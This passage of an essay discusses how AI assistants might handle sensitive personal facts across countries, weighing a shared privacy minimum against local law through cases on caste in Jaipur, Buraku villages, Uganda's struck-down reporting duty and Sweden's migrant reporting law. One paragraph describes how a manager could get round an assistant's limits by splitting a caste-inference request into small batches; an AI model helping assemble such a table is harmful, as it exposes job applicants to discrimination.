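Case-by-case judgement and the shared minimum lead to different answers only about the village. If the assistant weighs the woman's claim that she is writing a family history, it will answer a convincing liar and may refuse an honest woman who explains herself badly. Under a fixed Japanese rule, the assistant treats both women alike, though it sends the honest one to the municipal office.

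The minimum gives less help on other requests. When a user in Riyadh asks how to tell relatives why her sister missed a wedding, the three duties keep the sister's depression out of the draft unless the sister has agreed to share it. They don't determine how to word the message, or whether a vague excuse would cause more gossip than the truth, so the assistant would need to use its judgement or ask the user.

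The son also asks for a version of the report that hides the cancer. An assistant should refuse, even if all seven privacy rules allowed it, because none of them covers honesty.

### Restricting the act instead of the category

Under the minimum's first duty, the assistant may discuss traits such as caste and religion, but it may not infer them about a named person for somebody else. European law has begun to work this way too. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop may not use AI to pick out Muslim customers from camera footage, for example, though a historian may still use it to write about religion. The ban doesn't cover guesses from surnames, and caste isn't among the traits it lists.

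The next table compares a filter that blocks whole categories with a rule against inferring traits. Like the answers above, these are inferences.

| Request | Blocking the category | Restricting the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which scholarships can members of the Dusadh caste get? | Refuses | Answers |
| What do Ahmadis believe? | Refuses | Answers |
| Is my coworker an Ahmadi? | Refuses | Refuses |
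| Which villages in this prefecture are Buraku districts? | Refuses only if the filter covers places | Answers |
| What might my mother's symptoms mean? | Refuses | Refuses |

Restricting the inference is clearly better for the first two requests. People can learn about a group, and its members can get help, without anyone using the assistant to identify who belongs to it. Wrongly adding a trait to a rule against inference also does less harm than wrongly adding it to a category filter, because it blocks only guesses about individuals rather than a whole subject.

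The rule still needs a list, however. An assistant has to infer many things about named people, such as that "Dr. Mehta" is probably a doctor, so someone must decide which inferences to restrict. The rule also fails on the request about the villages, because it doesn't name a person. For Japan, the rule needs a local addition that covers places.

The rule also gives the wrong result for the mother's symptoms. A daughter who describes her mother's chest pain and numb arm is asking the assistant to infer a particular person's health condition, and her mother could die if it refuses. The rule therefore needs an exception for people looking after someone. To apply that exception, the assistant must again consider two of Nissenbaum's five facts, the recipient and the terms on which the information moves.

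A determined manager could split the task by requesting a table of 5,000 Rajasthani surnames with the caste each one suggests, then matching it to his applicants in a spreadsheet. The request is worded as a general question about surnames, but its size is some evidence of another purpose, since someone auditing hiring software needs perhaps twenty typical names per group. The assistant could reasonably supply the short list and decline the long one, though a patient manager could still build the table by asking for twenty names at a time.

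### Laws that demand exposure

All the rules so far assume that a law either protects a fact or ignores it, but some laws require people to reveal it. *The Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023* (2023) made sex between people of the same sex punishable by life imprisonment in Uganda. Section 14 required anyone who knew or reasonably suspected that a person had committed the offence, or intended to, to report it to the police. Lawyers were exempt, but doctors, priests and others bound by professional confidentiality weren't, and they got immunity from legal action if they broke it to make a report.

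Suppose a landlord in Kampala wrote to an assistant in January 2024, while the duty was in force. He described two men who shared one of his rooms, asked whether they were a couple, and wanted help writing a letter to the police. He may have been acting out of fear rather than malice, because the Act also set a penalty of up to seven years in prison for knowingly letting premises "for purposes of homosexuality".

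If the assistant had followed the law where the user was, it would have drafted the letter. The landlord's own setting would have allowed the letter too. Following both lists would have blocked it, since sexual orientation is a special category in the EU. The norms of the person described give no clear answer, because the two men's wishes conflicted with what Uganda's parliament said the country's norms were. Under the shared minimum, the assistant would have stopped at the landlord's first question, since that minimum rules out inferring a named person's sexual orientation for someone else.

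The assistant could still have explained the Act accurately, and that might have persuaded the landlord not to write. Under the Act, someone who is suspected of being homosexual but hasn't committed a sexual act doesn't commit the offence, so a guess that two tenants are a couple is poor evidence of a crime. The penalty for staying silent, up to five years in prison or a fine of 100 million shillings (roughly $26,000), applied only to offences against a child or a "vulnerable person". That term included refugees, the elderly and people who can't read, so the landlord couldn't be certain he was safe. But he was liable for his premises only if he knew how the tenants used them, and an assistant that confirmed his suspicion would have brought him closer to knowing.

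Access Now, a digital rights organization, says people also misused the duty by targeting others on dating apps and reporting them to the police.

On 3 April 2024, in *Consolidated Constitutional Petitions No. 14, 15, 16 & 85 of 2023* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Uganda struck down all of section 14. The judges held that the section damaged doctor-patient confidentiality, and with it the right to health. It could have forced a priest to report what he heard in confession and parents to report their own child. The judges also thought "reasonable suspicion" was too low a standard in a society with a marked aversion to homosexuality, and suggested that parliament should perhaps have required clear and convincing evidence. They didn't use Nissenbaum's theory, but they considered what compulsory reporting would do to medicine, religion and family life, which is quite close to her question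 of whether a change serves the purposes of the setting.

The same court upheld the offences themselves, finding that they reflected the "socio-cultural realities" of Ugandan society and didn't violate the right to privacy. Activists have appealed to the Supreme Court, but Chapter Four Uganda's *Hon. Fox Odoi-Oywelowo & 21 Others v Attorney General & 3 Others* explains that they don't challenge the part of the ruling that struck down section 14. The Supreme Court planned to hear the case on 31 March 2026, then postponed it without setting a new date, according to 76 Crimes' *Uganda Supreme Court delays action on anti-gay law* (2026). An assistant that followed local law would have reversed its answer to the landlord in April 2024, while a model trained on older text might still tell people they must report their neighbors.

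When the court struck down section 14, it called the section superfluous because the constitution already obliges citizens to help the authorities maintain law and order. So a developer that follows local law still has to decide whether this more general duty covers the two tenants.

According to *Ghana*, a statement by the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), Ghana's parliament passed a bill on 29 May 2026 that includes a similar reporting duty, with some exemptions for legal, media and healthcare professionals. The bill had not become law when the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI, 2026) condemned it in July.

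Sweden now has a reporting duty too. Since 13 July 2026, certain authorities must report, on their own initiative, anyone they have reason to assume has no right to stay in the country, according to the Riksdag's *Returns to increase*. In *Swedish parliament adopts “snitch law” against migrants*, PICUM, a network that defends undocumented people, names six agencies that must report, including the Tax Agency and the Pensions Agency. Teachers, doctors and social workers are exempt after widespread criticism, according to The National's *Sweden passes snitch law to deport immigrants* (2026), which puts the number of undocumented migrants at 30,000 to 50,000. Immigration status isn't on the EU's list of special categories, but California has since added it to its own list.

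A developer that blocked the Ugandan report and helped with every Swedish one would seem to trust Europeans and not Africans. The laws do differ. International law lets states control who lives in them, whereas the UN committee that oversees the main treaty on civil rights has held for three decades that privacy covers private sex between consenting adults. But if a clerk at the Pensions Agency asks whether an applicant called Hassan is probably in Sweden illegally, the assistant should refuse to guess from his name, just as it should refuse to guess about the tenants in Kampala. If the file contains an expired residence permit, the assistant can read out the date and explain the clerk's duty. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether it should also draft the report.

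A minimum that blocked all reporting would be much worse than no minimum. A Ugandan teacher who learns that an adult has abused a pupil should get help reporting it quickly, whatever the sex of the people involved. The Constitutional Court likewise accepted that doctors may have to report infections during an epidemic. These reports concern harm to somebody and are based on a child's account or a test result, while the landlord's letter would have been based on a guess about what two adults did in private.

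Developers can't simply ignore local law, and those with staff in a country may have to choose between complying and leaving. Under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should look for ways to honor internationally recognized rights when local law conflicts with them. They can often do this without openly defying the law. An assistant in Kampala could explain the law but decline to guess or to write the landlord's letter.

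### Whether a minimum is just a Western one

A minimum should rest on more than a developer's taste. The best candidate is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, which protects everyone from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. India, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan, Sweden, Uganda and the United States have all joined the treaty, so a developer that relies on it is holding their governments to a standard they accepted.

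The word "arbitrary" matters because the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, has said that interference can be arbitrary even when a statute allows it. In *Toonen v Australia*, a 1994 case about Tasmania's ban on sex between men, the committee rejected the argument that moral questions are purely a domestic matter. Uganda's court relied partly on Article 17 when it struck down the reporting duty. It found no breach of the privacy article in Uganda's constitution, so the treaty gave the two tenants a protection that the constitution's privacy article didn't.

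Article 17 has limits as a basis for a developer's rule. It binds states, not companies, and it doesn't list which facts are sensitive. Citing it also makes a weaker case in China, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which haven't joined.

The main objection is that such a minimum presents Western values as universal. *Constitutional Court pronounces itself on the Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023 of Uganda* (2024), a press summary from the Judiciary of Uganda, makes a version of this argument. It says that the world has no consensus on discrimination over sexual orientation, and that a bloc of UN member states has kept the subject out of binding treaties. It describes a conflict between universal rights and respect for different cultures, and another between individual autonomy and a society's right to determine its own way of life.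 The court also defends local values with a foreign precedent, the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, which relied on American history and traditions.

Some scholars make the objection about privacy in general. In 2007 Hanno Olinger, Johannes Britz and Martin Olivier argued that South Africa's draft data protection law drew heavily on Europe and very little on ubuntu, an African ethic that holds that a person is a person through other people. They suggested that someone who wants privacy in a strongly communal society may simply seem secretive. Critics sometimes cite as further evidence the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, which has no article on privacy.

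Other African and Asian writers disagree. Alex Makulilo, a Tanzanian legal scholar, has criticized the habit of attributing Africa's weak privacy laws to its communal culture, since that culture is neither uniform nor fixed. The Chinese ethicist Lü Yaohuai wrote in 2005 that the usual Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, had once suggested a shameful secret but had come to mean any personal information people preferred to keep to themselves. A society's norms can therefore change within a generation and still be its own.

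The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts from Buddhism, which denies that there is a permanent self and so seems to leave nobody who could have privacy. He replies that people can justify privacy by what it does, such as protecting them from abuse of power, and that violations of it grow out of greed, hatred and delusion. His practical conclusion is close to the European one but has quite different reasons behind it, which is the kind of agreement Ess hopes for.

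Courts have also answered the charge. When nine judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously recognized a right to privacy in 2017, they rejected the argument that privacy was only an elite concern, and one of them, Sharad Bobde, found ideas of privacy in ancient Indian texts. In 2010, Uganda's own High Court ruled against a local newspaper that had exposed people it believed to be gay and their homes. According to the Constitutional Court's 2024 judgment, the High Court found a threat to the privacy of person and home. After the 2024 judgment, Kaajal Ramjathan-Keogh, Africa director of the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), said in ICJ's *Uganda* that international human rights law required the Constitutional Court to strike down the whole Act.

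These replies are convincing against the claim that privacy itself is a Western idea, but less so against the narrower complaint that the particular lists and procedures are Western. The EU's list, for example, omits caste, and a rule that a patient must be the first to hear her diagnosis would impose one region's medical custom on the others. A minimum standard that restricts only a few acts avoids some of this, since it leaves a family in Nanjing free to decide who talks to the doctor.

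But no minimum can be neutral about a law like section 14. If an assistant declines to guess whether two tenants are a couple, it takes their side against a parliament that passed the law by an overwhelming majority. A developer should admit this instead of describing the rule as technical. The developer can also point out that the people asking for protection in Uganda were mostly Ugandans, including a member of parliament and a bishop.

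### Unknown places and the cost of asking

Several rules depend on where people are, and an assistant often lacks that information. A user may connect through a service that hides her location, and a business that builds a product on a model may not give the model its customers' locations. The assistant usually has even less information about the person described.

Knowing the location may not help much in choosing a definition, because people take their norms and risks with them when they move. Caste, for example, matters to many South Asian families in the United States. In February 2023 Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination, and that October California's governor vetoed a similar statewide bill. An assistant that follows local law might therefore give a software company's Seattle and San Francisco offices different answers about the same Indian engineer's caste.

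Where information is received can matter more than where the user is. Suppose a Ugandan student in Berlin asks for help with an email to his aunt in Kampala, and the assistant knows that he has a boyfriend. German law applies where he is and allows him to mention the relationship. The danger is in Kampala, where his aunt may show the email to others and his boyfriend may still live. A rule based only on the user's location misses this danger, while contextual integrity covers it because it takes the recipient into account.

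Conversations that span countries cause a further problem. A recruiter in Paris might paste in 200 applicants from a dozen countries and ask for a table with a column for religion. If the assistant followed each applicant's local norms, it would fill in some cells and leave others empty, and the recruiter could infer from the gaps roughly where each applicant came from. Leaving the whole column empty avoids this, so for lists of people a uniform answer is safer than a localized one, even if it is too strict for some of them.

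An assistant could avoid many mistakes by asking, but Flemings and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions cause "privacy fatigue", in which users stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. Filling in a twelve-field form for each of 30 colleagues could produce 360 questions, and few people would read the last hundred. Their system is meant to interrupt less often, but they assume that requests for data are genuine and not designed to manipulate the agent, which the people using dating apps in Uganda couldn't safely assume.

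Asking the user is also pointless if the decision belongs to someone else. The manager in Jaipur would confirm that he wants the applicants' castes. Asking the person described would be better, but it is often impossible. Even asking the right person can expose her. "Should I mention your pregnancy?" is considerate in private, but it reveals the pregnancy to a manager who can see her screen.

The assistant should therefore ask the user only when the answer would change what it does and the user is entitled to give that answer. When nobody can answer, it should prefer the mistake that someone can still correct. For example, it should leave a possibly sensitive fact out of a draft email to Kampala, because it can add the fact later but can't take back the email once it arrives.
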